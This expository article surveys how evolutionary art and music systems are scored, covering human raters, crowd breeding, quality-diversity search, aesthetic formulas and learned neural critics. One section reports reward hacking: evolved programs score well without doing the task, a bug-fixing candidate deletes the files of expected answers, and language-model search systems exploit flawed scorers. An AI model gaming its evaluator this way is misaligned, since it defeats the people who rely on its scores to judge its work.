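# Learned Fitness Functions in Open-Ended Creative Search

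## How evolutionary search works and why it needs an evaluator

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods for finding good designs, modelled on natural selection. A program makes a batch of candidates, scores each one, keeps the best, and builds the next batch by copying the survivors with small random changes. The fitness function is the rule that gives each candidate its score. The evaluator is whatever supplies the score, whether a person, a formula, a program or a trained model.

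Engineers can measure a robot's speed in simulation or on a track, but there is no comparable measurement of how good a picture, tune or story is. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore tried to learn a score for quality from data, using neural networks and probabilistic models, though they disagree about where the data should come from. Much of this work concerns open-ended search, which is meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things and has no final goal at which it stops. This makes evaluation harder, because there is no end point at which a misleading score would be discovered.

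### The loop on one small example

Suppose the candidates are greyscale images, and a formula turns each pixel's position into a brightness. Let x run from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and y from −1 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Brightness 0 is black and 1 is white, and anything below 0 is also black. The formula |x| then produces a black line down the middle that fades to white at both sides. The formula is the genotype, the code that offspring inherit, and the picture it produces is the phenotype.

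The program starts by writing 20 random formulas and drawing them. Most are dull. The evaluator gives |x| the highest score, so the program throws the others away, copies |x| 20 times and alters the copies at random. In one copy, the function changes and |x| becomes cos x, which draws a soft bright band. In another, |x| becomes part of a larger formula, max(|x|, |y|), which draws nested squares, black at the centre and pale at the edges. The evaluator scores the squares highest, and one of the randomly altered copies of their formula is sin(20 · max(|x|, |y|)), which draws concentric dark and light frames.

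Those mutations come from a system described in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991), which used them to breed colour images from formulas. The system also mated formulas by inserting a piece of one parent into another. Sims counted 61 possible children for one pair of short formulas.

Variation changes the formula at random, while the evaluator scores the picture and needs to know nothing about the formula. All the direction in the search therefore comes from the scores. If the evaluator had preferred the soft band, the same program would have gone on to breed soft bands. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe such methods as "black box" optimisation because the algorithm receives a candidate's performance without access to the function that determined it. Because evolutionary search needs only scores, it can be used where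 no equation for quality exists, but an error in the score passes directly into the results.

### People as the evaluator

The simplest way to score pictures is to have a person judge them. The biologist Richard Dawkins did this in 1986 with a program that accompanied his book *The Blind Watchmaker*. It drew branching stick figures, called "biomorphs", from nine numbers that served as genes. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, Dawkins recalled that the parent appeared in the middle of the screen, surrounded by its mutated offspring. The user clicked on one, which moved to the centre and produced fourteen offspring of its own. Repeated selection turned twig-like figures into shapes that looked like insects and flowers. A later version had sixteen genes, including ones for symmetry and repeated body segments, and users could breed a much wider range of shapes.

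Dawkins wanted to teach biology, but artists took up the method. Bullock (2006) pointed out in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* that artists ordinarily both make things and choose among them, whereas with this method the computer makes them and the artist only chooses. This is called interactive evolution. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveys its uses, which range from animation and music to fitting hearing aids.

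Sims had a person select the images because visual success is difficult to measure automatically and, since it depends on opinion, there is no single best image to find. This made the search much smaller. Conventional evolutionary programs worked with populations of 100 to 1,000 or more, while Sims showed the user 20 to 40 images and let one or two reproduce. Interesting pictures often took at least 10 to 40 generations. Some selection was still automatic, because a program could score speed. It estimated how long each formula would take to draw and discarded the slow ones before the user saw them.

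### The fitness bottleneck

A modest run, with 50 candidates in each of 50 generations, requires 2,500 judgements. A person who spends 5 seconds on each image would need about three and a half hours without a break. If the candidates are 30-second pieces of music, listening to them all would take about 21 hours. A run with 1,000 candidates in each of 1,000 generations is routine when a program does the scoring, but at 5 seconds an image it would take one person 58 days, working around the clock.

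In *GenJam Populi*, Biles and Eign describe the fitness bottleneck that arises when a person has to evaluate the candidates. Their program GenJam improvises jazz solos while a listener types "g" for good or "b" for bad, which raises or lowers the fitness of the bar and phrase then playing. The listener has to hear each solo in real time, so evaluation can go no faster than the music. At a one-day technology fair where passers-by took turns at the keyboard, GenJam completed about 15 generations. Biles and Eign contrast this with problems where an algorithm can at least determine which of two candidates is better. On those problems, a program can run unattended for hundreds or thousands of generations.

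Biles and his colleagues tried using more listeners. At a 1994 concert, audience members held up cards, green side for approval and red for dislike, and Biles typed in their overall verdict. Later, each listener got a box with two buttons. The team called it a "naive assumption" that this would make feedback faster and more reliable. Their caution was sensible, since listeners who disagree can cancel one another out.

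### Spreading the work over a crowd

Pooling users' votes worked badly in the Living Image Project, a website that ran from 2006 to 2007. Visitors voted on a shared population of pictures, and 300 votes produced one new generation. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports that the population had advanced by only 25 generations after 14 months and 8,346 votes. Users also had no way to coordinate, so it was hard to evolve the pictures towards anything recognisable.

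Picbreeder, a website that Secretan and colleagues opened in August 2007, did away with voting. A visitor saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, repeated this for as long as it was interesting, and published the result. Any other visitor could then "branch" that image by breeding a copy in whatever direction they liked, leaving the original unchanged. This let visitors share the work of breeding an image without having to agree on its direction.

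The genotype of a Picbreeder image is a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that, like the formulas above, draws an image by computing a colour for each pixel position. Its inputs are x, y and the distance from the centre, and its outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. The nodes in between apply simple functions such as a sine or a bell curve. A sine repeats, so it gives stripes and rows. A bell curve has equal values on either side of its peak, so it gives mirror symmetry, which is useful for faces. An algorithm called NEAT starts with small networks and adds nodes and connections over the generations, so images can become more detailed over a long line of descent.

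Branching relieved the bottleneck. Secretan and colleagues cite Takagi's estimate that one person typically lasts 10 to 20 generations. The session that produced a published Picbreeder image averaged about 20 generations, but the total was about 151 when its ancestors' sessions were included. At 15 images a screen, a chain of people viewed over 2,200 images along the way. Only 2 percent of the 763 images in the site's top-rated category had taken 20 generations or fewer.

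Among rated Picbreeder images, total generations and average rating were barely correlated (0.088), which gives little evidence that more generations make better pictures. Human selection seems to have mattered more than the number of generations. When the researchers evolved CPPNs with random selection for similar numbers of generations, they got structured patterns that resembled nothing in particular, whereas Picbreeder's users got faces, animals and landscapes. Participation was uneven, with one user publishing over 2,500 of the roughly 7,500 images that the site held in 2010. Picbreeder remains the standard example of open-ended search with human evaluators, and *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reruns it with vision-language models in place of the users.

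DarwinTunes applied crowd selection to music, with listeners sharing one population. In *Evolution of Music by Public Choice* (2012), MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues let short audio loops mate and mutate for 2,513 generations while 6,931 people rated them. The researchers later had listeners rate loops from different generations side by side to see whether the music had improved. Average likability rose quickly for about 600 generations and then levelled off, according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*.

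One might blame the levelling-off on the listeners, who could have grown bored or run out of shared taste. MacCallum and colleagues tested for the cause with the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the trait of loop $i$ (for example, how clear its chords are), $w_i$ is the number of offspring it leaves, $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w_i$, and $\Delta z_i$ is the difference between its offspring's average trait and its own. The covariance term measures selection, and it is positive when loops with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term measures transmission, and it is negative when offspring tend to have less of the trait than their parents. The stall came mostly from transmission. Offspring were keeping less of their parents' qualities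 than before, plausibly because a random splice does more damage to a good chord sequence than to noise. A flat curve is therefore not enough to show that the evaluator is at fault, because the way a search generates variation can also stall it.

### Keeping many winners at once

A search that keeps only the top scorers tends to converge on one or a few kinds of candidate, which is a poor result when the aim is a varied body of work. Quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate found of each of many different kinds. Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites is among the simplest algorithms of this type. For images it could run as follows:

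1. The user chooses a score and a few features by which images differ. Take overall brightness and left-right symmetry, and divide each into 20 steps. This makes a grid of 400 cells.
2. The program generates some random genotypes, draws the images, measures their features and scores, and puts each into the cell that matches its features. If two land in the same cell, the higher scorer stays.
3. The program picks an occupied cell at random and makes a mutated copy of its occupant, sometimes mixing in a second parent.
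4. It draws the new image and measures its features and score.
5. If the matching cell is empty, the new image moves in. If the cell has an occupant, the new image replaces it only by scoring higher. The program then returns to step 3 and carries on until time or money runs out.

The grid and the candidates kept in it so far make up the archive. A dark, lopsided picture competes only with other dark, lopsided pictures. Offspring can land in a different cell from their parent, so a picture that is mediocre for its own kind may be the ancestor of an excellent one of another kind. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches that each targeted one cell. Some cells may stay empty, either because no genotype fits them or because the search never finds one.

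Seeking diversity makes the evaluation bottleneck worse. MAP-Elites needs many evaluations, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledged in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, which proposes a version that needs fewer. An average of 50 candidates for each of the 400 cells requires 20,000 judgements, or nearly 28 hours at 5 seconds each. MAP-Elites also replaces a cell's occupant only when a new candidate outscores it, so an image that the evaluator badly overrates can keep its cell for the rest of the run.

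### Learning the evaluator

In 1991, Sims suggested saving all the choices that users make over many evolutions and building a system that could generalise from them about what makes an image visually successful. Sims called this "a difficult challenge", and researchers were soon training neural networks to replace the human rater. Such a network is a learned evaluator, meaning that its scoring rule comes from fitting a model to data rather than from a programmer writing it by hand. It can score thousands of images in the time a person takes to score one.

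The evaluator's score is only a proxy for the target, which is what people want from the search. In gaming, also known as reward hacking, the search finds candidates that score high because of the evaluator's errors, not because they serve the target. If a model were trained on Picbreeder choices in which the chosen images happened to be more symmetrical than the rest, a search against that model might fill up with harsh mirrored stripes that outscore every picture a person ever chose. This can happen without anyone intending it, because selection favours whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong.

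Drift occurs when the evaluator's standard, or the human standard behind it, changes over time and the two no longer match. A model that keeps retraining during a search may gradually come to reward something its makers never asked for. Drift can also occur if the model never retrains, because users who have seen a thousand faces may now want something else.

Learned evaluators resemble the surrogate models common in engineering, but their errors are harder to check. A surrogate approximates a score that is known but slow to compute. If a simulator needs an hour to test a robot design, an engineer can train a fast model to predict the simulator's result and use that model in the search. The surrogate will make errors and the search may well exploit them, but the engineer can run the simulator on the winning designs, measure the prediction errors, and retrain. A learned evaluator of taste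 has no simulator behind it. Its makers can and should ask people again, but people disagree with one another and change their minds, and asking them is the work the model was supposed to remove.

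## Why creative tasks have no objective that can simply be written down

With a hand-written formula for what people like, a program could score millions of candidates, and no one would have to collect ratings or retrain a model. People have proposed such formulas for nearly a century, and looking at how they work makes it easier to see what they leave out.

### Two formulas for visual quality

In 1933 the mathematician George Birkhoff proposed that an object's aesthetic value is its order divided by its complexity, and applied the ratio to flat outlines. A square scores well because it has a lot of symmetry for only four sides. Machado, Romero and Manaris, in *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics*, say this was probably the first formal measurement of aesthetics. The ratio is flawed as a fitness function because a search can raise it just by lowering the complexity, and so will tend towards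 very plain shapes.

Machado and Amílcar Cardoso designed a measure that avoids this by rewarding an image for being complex and yet easy to perceive. Their hypothesis was that pleasure comes from finding a compact mental version of a complicated sight. The formula is

$$\text{value} = \frac{CV^{a}}{\left(CP(t_1)\times CP(t_0)\right)^{b}} \times \frac{1}{\left(\dfrac{CP(t_1)-CP(t_0)}{CP(t_1)}\right)^{c}}$$

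CV is the complexity of the image itself. The program compresses the image as a JPEG and divides the error by the compression ratio, so an image that JPEG distorts heavily and barely shrinks has a high CV. CP is the complexity of the percept, the viewer's mental version of the image. It is calculated the same way, but with fractal compression, which describes an image by the similarities between its parts. The times t₀ and t₁ are an earlier and a later moment of looking, which the program imitates by compressing first with less detail and then with more. The first fraction is large when CV is high and CP is low, and the second is large when CP stays steady as detail is added. The exponents a, b and c set how much each part counts. A fern should score higher than random static, which has a high CV but also a high CP, because the fern's fronds repeat the shape of the whole.

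If CP hardly changes between the two moments, the last denominator approaches zero and the value grows without limit, whatever the picture looks like. For use in evolution, Machado and Cardoso cap CV and set a minimum for each denominator.

The measure scored higher than the average person on the Design Judgment Test, a psychological test of taste in abstract designs. NEvAr, a program that evolves formulas much as Sims's did, used it as a fitness function and produced a wide range of images without a person choosing among them. Machado and colleagues claim only "arguable aesthetic merit" for these images. The measure handles only greyscale and ignores what a picture shows. Galanter (2009), in *Truth to Process*, judged that formulaic theories of aesthetics had come and gone without much success. Some artists use written rules only to discard the worst candidates before a person looks at the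 rest, which is a much easier task for a formula.

### Whose taste, and when

Different people using NEvAr by hand preferred different things, so anyone writing a formula has to decide whose taste it should match. Averaging everyone's ratings is also a choice, and it can favour pictures that nobody loves. If half an audience rates a picture 10 and the other half rates it 2, it averages 6 and loses to a picture that everyone rates 7. The artists Komar and Melamid polled the public about what it wanted in a painting and then painted the answers. Galanter cites the project as both a demonstration and a satire of how polling leads to mediocre work. More data on people's preferences would not settle which picture to favour, because that depends on what the search is for.

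The value of a picture also depends on which pictures already exist. Machado and colleagues note that a user may tire of one type of imagery and start to care more about novelty than about how good an image looks. A successful search can therefore change what the user wants from it. The five-hundredth convincing butterfly is worth less than the first, but Machado and Cardoso's formula would give two equally good butterflies the same score because its only input is the image. Johnson (2016), in *Fitness in Evolutionary Art and Music*, suggests testing such measures on a sequence of works that art historians regard as leading from the beginnings of a style to its peak.

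Past examples help least in judging work that is really new. In *Digits that are not*, Kazakçı, Cherti and Kégl (2016) cite *The Large Glass*, which Marcel Duchamp worked on from 1915 to 1923. In 1934 Duchamp made a box of notes and drawings to help explain it, and critics are still offering new interpretations. A model fitted to the art of 1914 would have had no comparable work to learn from. Their other example is the first smartphone, which critics faulted for having no stylus because they were judging it by earlier devices.

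It is hard to judge genuinely new work with a score derived from old work. Machado and colleagues expect that a score learned from ratings of a system's earlier images will mostly lead evolution back to those images or similar ones. Kazakçı and colleagues suspect more generally that if a thing's value is easy to determine, it may not be genuinely new. That seems too strong as a rule, since people can like a new tune the first time they hear it.

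### Steps that do not resemble the result

Even an exact target can be a poor guide for a search. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six images from Picbreeder, ranging from a simple first-generation pattern to a skull, and tried to evolve each one again. They used the same NEAT algorithm, kind of network and software that had produced the originals, so the system was known to be capable of producing them.

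A similarity score replaced the human user. It compared the candidate with the target on a grid of 128 by 128 pixels, looking at the brightness of each pixel and at the change in brightness between neighbours. Each difference between a candidate's value c and the target's value t became

$$d = 1 - e^{-5|c-t|}$$

and fitness was 1 − err², where err is the average of all the d values. A run succeeded if its fitness passed 0.75. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation where Picbreeder has 15.

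| Target | Generations, original | Connections, original | Successful runs (of 20) | Generations, successful runs | Connections, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 5 | 14 | 3,774 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 | 11 | 3,500 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 16 | 1 | 4,840 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 12 | 0 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 75 | 0 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 57 | 0 | – | – |

Picbreeder's users reached the skull in 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 images in total. All 20 automated runs that selected images for similarity to the skull failed, though each could generate 4.5 million images. A bad similarity score is a less likely cause because Woolley and Stanley had tested the score in a preliminary experiment. They gave evolution the correct network structure for the Simple image and let it adjust only the five connection weights, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded, in a median of 135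 generations.

Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that an image's ancestors seldom look like it. The skull descends from pictures that resemble a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which users kept because they liked them. Earle and colleagues found that the published ancestors of one Picbreeder car include a face, an eye and a frog. A search that scores images by their resemblance to a skull discards the dish. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better comparison formula would make matters worse, because the search would reject such images more reliably. The search instead favours small fixes that bring one part of the picture closer to the target. These fixes accumulate, which is why even the successful runs ended with oversized networks.

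The contest was somewhat unfair to the automated search, which had to find one particular image, while Picbreeder's users only had to find something interesting. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that a person trying to breed the skull again from scratch would find it virtually impossible. They answer that Picbreeder's real result is a steady supply of interesting images, not any single one.

Later experiments show that the failure also depended on the search method. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) found that quality-diversity search matched user-evolved images far better than a search that selected only for similarity to the target. They had predicted this because quality-diversity search keeps an archive, which protects odd-looking intermediates from being discarded. In *Towards Stepping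 Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, Dean and Cheney scored similarity with a trained vision network, gave the image-generating networks extra wave-shaped inputs, and adjusted their weights by backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. Over five targets, four of them from Picbreeder, the average match rose from 0.44 with ordinary NEAT to 0.71, where 1 is perfect, although a dolphin remained difficult to match throughout.

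Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, reproduced the skull almost exactly by rearranging the original network into regular layers and training new weights on the finished picture. The copy is very different inside. Changing one weight in the original can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing one in the copy just distorts the picture. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a similar contrast for the butterfly. A score computed from the picture alone would be the same for the original and the copy, although the original is probably a much better parent.

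A target can therefore sometimes be written down, but all of these methods had the finished picture to compare against, which a search for new work does not. Resemblance to a goal is still a poor way to decide which early candidates to keep. Lehman and Stanley, in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), expect it to get worse as goals become more ambitious, so they proposed rewarding novelty instead.

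### Scores that miss their author's intention

Engineers often know what they want and can write a score for it, but evolution still finds ways to score well without doing the job. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers, many of this kind. In one from 1994, Sims bred virtual creatures to move across the ground and scored each by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over, some with a somersault. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

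Closing one loophole in a scoring rule can open another. The researcher Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Evolution produced a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot off the floor and toppled head first, swinging the foot high into the air without jumping.

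GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving it. Its fitness function compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to it and to other candidates. Search systems that use language models also exploit flaws in written scoring functions.

The researchers could recognise these failures because they knew what success looked like, and a toppling pole was clearly not jumping. A strange picture with a high score is harder to classify, because it may exploit a flaw in the fitness function or be a real discovery. Johnson describes a project that used a face detector as the fitness function. Many of the evolved images exploited flaws in the detector and looked nothing like faces, but Johnson thought they had more conceptual depth than obvious faces would have had. If Johnson is right, the artists'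 stated aim was not the best description of what made the images valuable.

### The fitness function barrier

Kazakçı and colleagues object to any standard of value that comes from outside the system, even one that works well. By the usual definition, a creative act produces something both new and valuable. If a designer fixes the standard before the search begins, the search can find new ways to meet it but cannot find a new kind of value. In their view, having a human user judge the results does not help, because the value still comes from outside the system. Either way, the system is only a "construction machine". They call this limit the fitness function barrier, and it would apply to both Picbreeder and Birkhoff's ratio.

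In their own experiment, Kazakçı and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, trained on a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits. They gave it random images and fed each output back in until the image stopped changing. The resulting images have the strokes and loops of handwriting, but most are not digits, and they fall into clusters that look like new types of symbol. The system does not rank these symbols, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not yet have a value function of its own.

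Perhaps no creative system could satisfy a rule against standards that originate outside it. Johnson discusses a system that invents its own fitness functions by forming theories about its images, and observes that it too must eventually apply some aesthetic measure, however abstract. In the digit experiment, the designers chose the training images and trained the network to minimise squared pixel error. A person's taste comes partly from teachers, upbringing and biology, so the rule would disqualify human artists as well.

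A fixed standard can also produce unpredictable results. Lehman and colleagues trace the creativity of natural evolution to the single test of reproduction, which organisms can pass in many ways. The comparison is imperfect, because what it takes to reproduce changes as other species evolve. The argument against fixed standards is more convincing as a warning about narrow ones, such as order divided by complexity, which allow far less variety than reproduction does. Johnson similarly argues that work that is creative in an unanticipated way will never win under a fixed aesthetic measure.

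### What evolutionary artists have used

Johnson classified papers on evolutionary art and music, most of them from 2003 to 2012, by what their fitness functions were based on. Some papers appear in more than one class.

| Basis of fitness | Source of the score | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human interaction | People's ratings, choices or physical reactions | 56 |
| Aesthetic measure | A fixed function, usually one that the designer wrote | 41 |
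| Endogenous | Survival or local behaviour inside an artificial world | 22 |
| Seeds and targets | Example works or configurations that guide the evolution | 11 |
| Critics and co-evolution | Artificial critics that develop alongside the works | 10 |
| Corpus | A collection of existing works, usually through a function fitted to it | 8 |

Most evaluators in the table were people or fixed functions. Learned evaluators were uncommon, though slightly more common than the table shows, because Johnson counts some models of a user's preferences as human interaction.

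Johnson also sorted the papers by what the score applies to. In 92 entries it applies to one complete work at a time, and in 52 the evolutionary process is itself the artwork. The score applies to a set of works together in only two papers, so hardly any of these systems could account for how one work's value depends on the others around it.

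## The case for learning the evaluator from people's choices and works

People can judge a picture or a tune without being able to state the rule they are using. *Evolving Line Drawings* (1993) describes a program that helps crime witnesses produce a likeness of a suspect. Witnesses have trouble recalling a face in enough detail to describe it, but they are good at recognising one. They therefore rate how closely each face shown by the program resembles the suspect, and the program breeds new faces from the ratings. Witnesses apply a complex fitness test without consciously understanding it.

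Supporters of learned evaluators want to treat taste the same way. They argue that if nobody can write the rule down, researchers should collect examples of its results and fit a model to them. Spector and Alpern, in *Induction and Recapitulation of Deep Musical Structure*, did not want to wait for philosophers to agree on a theory of aesthetics. They let users supply the critic as a separate component, along with a collection of highly valued works, so the same system could serve different tastes. McCormack and Lomas (2020), in *Understanding Aesthetic Evaluation using Deep Learning*, aim only to model one artist's taste and use the model to assist that artist. They consider a complete measure of aesthetic value very difficult or impossible for current models, partly because a person's judgement depends on mood, experience and setting.

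An evaluator can learn from choices people made or works they admire. Choices are slow to collect, but they record what people rejected as well as what they liked. Admired works already exist in large numbers, but a collection of masterpieces gives the model no bad examples for contrast. Romero, Machado and Santos Ares (2014), in *Artificial Music Critics*, point out that a generative program could quickly produce a large training set for people to rate. Such a set would represent only the kind of work the program usually makes.

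### The neural critics of the 1990s

*AI Methods in Algorithmic Composition* (Fernández and Vico, 2014) names NEUROGEN, Gibson and Byrne's 1991 composing program, as the earliest system to combine neural networks with evolution. One network scored the intervals between pitches, another scored the overall structure, and the program combined their outputs into a fitness score. *Evolutionary Music* (Biles, 2004) also lists a network that scored rhythms before the program added any pitches, and a few simple rules for harmony. Dividing the evaluation this way gave each network a smaller pattern to learn. However, NEUROGEN encoded music in a rigid binary form that severely limited its use, and better evaluation networks would not have fixed this.

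In the same year, Lewis supplied the missing bad examples by training a network on patterns that ranged from random notes to very good music, each scored for musicality. To compose, Lewis started from a random pattern and repeatedly changed it in the direction that raised the network's score. This took so much computing that Lewis tried it only on short, simple pieces.

In *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images* (1994), Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem tried to automate the kind of image breeding that Sims had introduced, by learning a user's preferences from interactive sessions and then evolving similar images without the user. The images the user selected in each generation served as examples of good images. They compared five network designs.

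Norton, Heath and Ventura write in *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist* that the attempt had minimal success. Baluja and colleagues gave the network every pixel of each image and noted how hard it was to learn from such a large input with so few examples. Even a 50-by-50-pixel colour image contains 7,500 numbers, while an evening of breeding might yield a few hundred labelled pictures. With so many more numbers than examples, a network can easily find patterns that fit the training pictures by chance and fail on new ones.

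Spector and Alpern instead trained their evaluator on admired works. Their project, GenBebop, evolved programs that answered a short jazz phrase with one of their own. In the 1994 version, the evaluator consisted of rules from jazz method books, such as keeping a balance between familiar and new rhythms. In 1995 they replaced it with a three-layer network with 192 inputs, 96 units in the middle layer and 2 outputs, which Spector describes as trained on a small set of Charlie Parker melodies. The evolved programs scored well with the network, but their music did not appeal artistically to its own author. The rule-based version had been disappointing in the same way. According to Biles, a hybrid of the rules and the network worked best.

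### Why GenJam's network failed

GenJam, the jazz program whose listeners type "g" or "b" as it plays, already produced ratings that could be used to train a learned critic. Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996), in *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA* (an interactive genetic algorithm), trained neural networks on melodies that human mentors had rated. They used cascade correlation, which starts with a very small network and adds units one at a time to reduce the remaining error. The attempt failed, and Fernández and Vico report that the networks did not generalise satisfactorily from their training sets. Biles later took the view that neural fitness functions for music seldom generalise, that the features researchers feed them miss the essence of the music, and that they leave out the context of each musical idea.

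The way GenJam collects ratings helps explain these faults. Each keypress moves the current bar's fitness by one point, according to *Life with GenJam* (Biles, 2019). Some mentors pressed a key on every beat, while others did so only once every several bars, so a fitness of 8 could come from strong approval or from a habit of frequent tapping. Mentors also need time to react, so GenJam credits anything they type during the first two beats of a bar to the previous bar.

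The mentor also rates a bar as it sounded on that occasion. GenJam stores each bar as positions in a scale and takes the scale from the chord the rhythm section is playing, so the same bar produces different notes over different chords. A weak neighbouring bar may also make a good one sound worse.

Mentors nevertheless tended to report that successive generations improved. Biles explains that selection works as long as better bars get higher ratings, whether by 1 point or by 30. A network trained to predict the ratings has a harder task, because much of their variation comes from typing habits and musical context. Ratings good enough for selection may therefore be too noisy to train a critic.

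Biles then put the musical knowledge into the generator. A later version of GenJam starts with 16 phrases from a published collection of jazz licks and recombines them in ways designed to keep the results musical. It has no explicit fitness function, on the reasoning that ideas need no testing if the generator produces only good ones. Biles jokingly debated whether this still counted as evolutionary computation. This design suits a performer who needs competent solos, but a program that only recombines good phrases has no way to identify something better.

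Others have since returned to the original plan. *Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Judge Fitness in Musical Genetic Algorithms* (2017) describes a GenJam-like system whose critic was a recurrent network, which processes notes in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. The network could replace human feedback, but it still had many weaknesses.

### GP-Music and the limits of a low test error

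Johanson and Poli (1998) had more success with *GP-Music*. Their system evolved small programs that write short melodies. With a person rating the melodies, it produced pleasant tunes in runs of 10 generations with 20 melodies each, or 200 ratings. Johanson and Poli then trained a network on a user's ratings and used it to rate melodies in the user's place. These automated runs had up to 50 generations of 500 melodies, or 25,000 ratings.

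*GP-Music*, Arnold's seminar presentation on the system, describes how the network rates a melody. Each note or rest enters as a number. Each unit in the next layer takes a short run of notes, such as four, and the run shifts by a fixed step from one unit to the next. All these units use the same weights, so the network can handle melodies of any length and has few weights to learn. Two more layers combine the results into a rating from 1 to 100.

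The researchers trained this network on 100 ratings and tested it on another 100. Its average error was 7.16 points, which they counted as a success. The best tunes from the automated runs were pleasant, but generally not as nice as those from runs with a human rater. Longer runs did not give consistently better tunes. The automated runs could make 125 times as many evaluations as the human runs, but this did not compensate for the lower quality of the judgements.

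The test ratings came from a session with a human rater, but the automated search could produce melodies very different from those in the session. Low error on the session's melodies is therefore weak evidence of low error on the search's melodies. For this reason, Romero and colleagues proposed a more demanding test, in which an evolutionary program would search for work that the critic rates highly and they would check whether any of it is poor.

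### Giving the model better inputs

The networks of the 1990s struggled partly because they had to learn both what a picture or melody contains and what people like about it from the same small set of examples. Romero and colleagues separated these tasks. A fixed program measures features of the work, and a trainable network evaluates the work using only those measurements.

To check whether the features carried enough information, they trained the network to identify composers. Their program reduced each of 741 scores by Scarlatti, Purcell, Bach, Chopin and Debussy to 81 numbers describing how often different pitches, durations and intervals occurred. The network identified the composer correctly for 100 of 106 test pieces. With only the 30 most heavily weighted numbers, it was still right on 99. The features capture style, but recognising Bach is much easier than telling good Bach from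 bad, because every training piece has an undisputed label.

Fernández and Vico describe a 2007 system by Manaris and colleagues whose feature-based critic was a neural network that learned to recognise pieces whose statistics follow Zipf's law, under which a few events are very common and most are rare. Human testers found the evolved music pleasing. Klinger and Rudolph, however, found that decision trees, which reach a rating through a series of yes-or-no tests, performed better than neural networks and gave ratings that were easier to understand.

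Features also make it possible to learn from how people describe images. Norton and colleagues built DARCI, a program that evolves ways of filtering a photograph so that it matches an adjective such as "happy". Visitors to a website labelled images, and DARCI trained a separate network for each of 211 adjective meanings, using 102 measured features. Each meaning had an average of just over 33 positive examples. The networks estimate whether a picture fits a description, which people agree on more easily than whether it is good. Half of DARCI's fitness score comes from the networks, and the other half from a formula that penalises results too close to the original photograph or too far from it.

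McCormack and Lomas used a large neural network to extract image features. Lomas, an artist who grows intricate cell-like forms on a computer, had rated 1,774 images of them from 0 to 10 over several weeks of breeding the forms. The researchers adapted ResNet-50, a network already trained to recognise objects in 1.2 million photographs, to predict these ratings. On 353 images held back for testing, its typical error (root mean square) was 0.716 points, compared with 1.88 for a model given only the 12 numbers from which each form grows.

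The predictions were close to the artist's own ratings, but the test was fairly easy. About one image in seven was blank, and so simple to rate, and all the images came from one artist's work with one system. McCormack and Lomas used the version of the model based on the 12 numbers to draw maps of unexplored forms, but Lomas, rather than the model, decided where to look.

### Preference models and the Bradley–Terry formula

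Ratings have the weakness that GenJam's mentors exposed, which is that people use a scale differently. One way round it is to show a person two items and ask which is better. A preference model is a model trained on such choices to predict which item people would prefer. Many use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score s and says that

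$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_B - s_A}}$$

Suppose a picture of a skull scores 2, one of a butterfly scores 1 and one of stripes scores 0. A person then chooses the skull over the butterfly with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, and over the stripes with probability 0.88. If two pictures have equal scores, a person chooses each half the time.

Training fits the scores to recorded choices. The penalty for each choice is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave the item the person picked. The penalty is 0.31 if someone picks the skull over the butterfly and 1.31 if they pick the butterfly. Training then raises the chosen item's score and lowers the other's in proportion to 1 − P, so the unexpected choice, the butterfly, moves the scores almost three times as far as the expected one. If people prefer the skull in 73 of every 100 comparisons, these adjustments cancel out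 when the skull's score is 1 point higher than the butterfly's.

Bradley and Terry's method needs comparisons for every item it scores. In a modern preference model, a neural network computes the score from the picture or text, so a search can score candidates that nobody has seen.

Comparisons do not always work better than ratings. GP-Music had an option for users to compare melodies in pairs, from which the program calculated scores from 1 to 100. Comparing every pair in a population of 20 takes 190 comparisons, which Arnold calls extremely slow. Biles notes that the network trained on direct ratings "worked less badly". A network that generalises can learn from a sample of the pairs, which makes the method more practical, but each comparison still provides less information than a careful rating.

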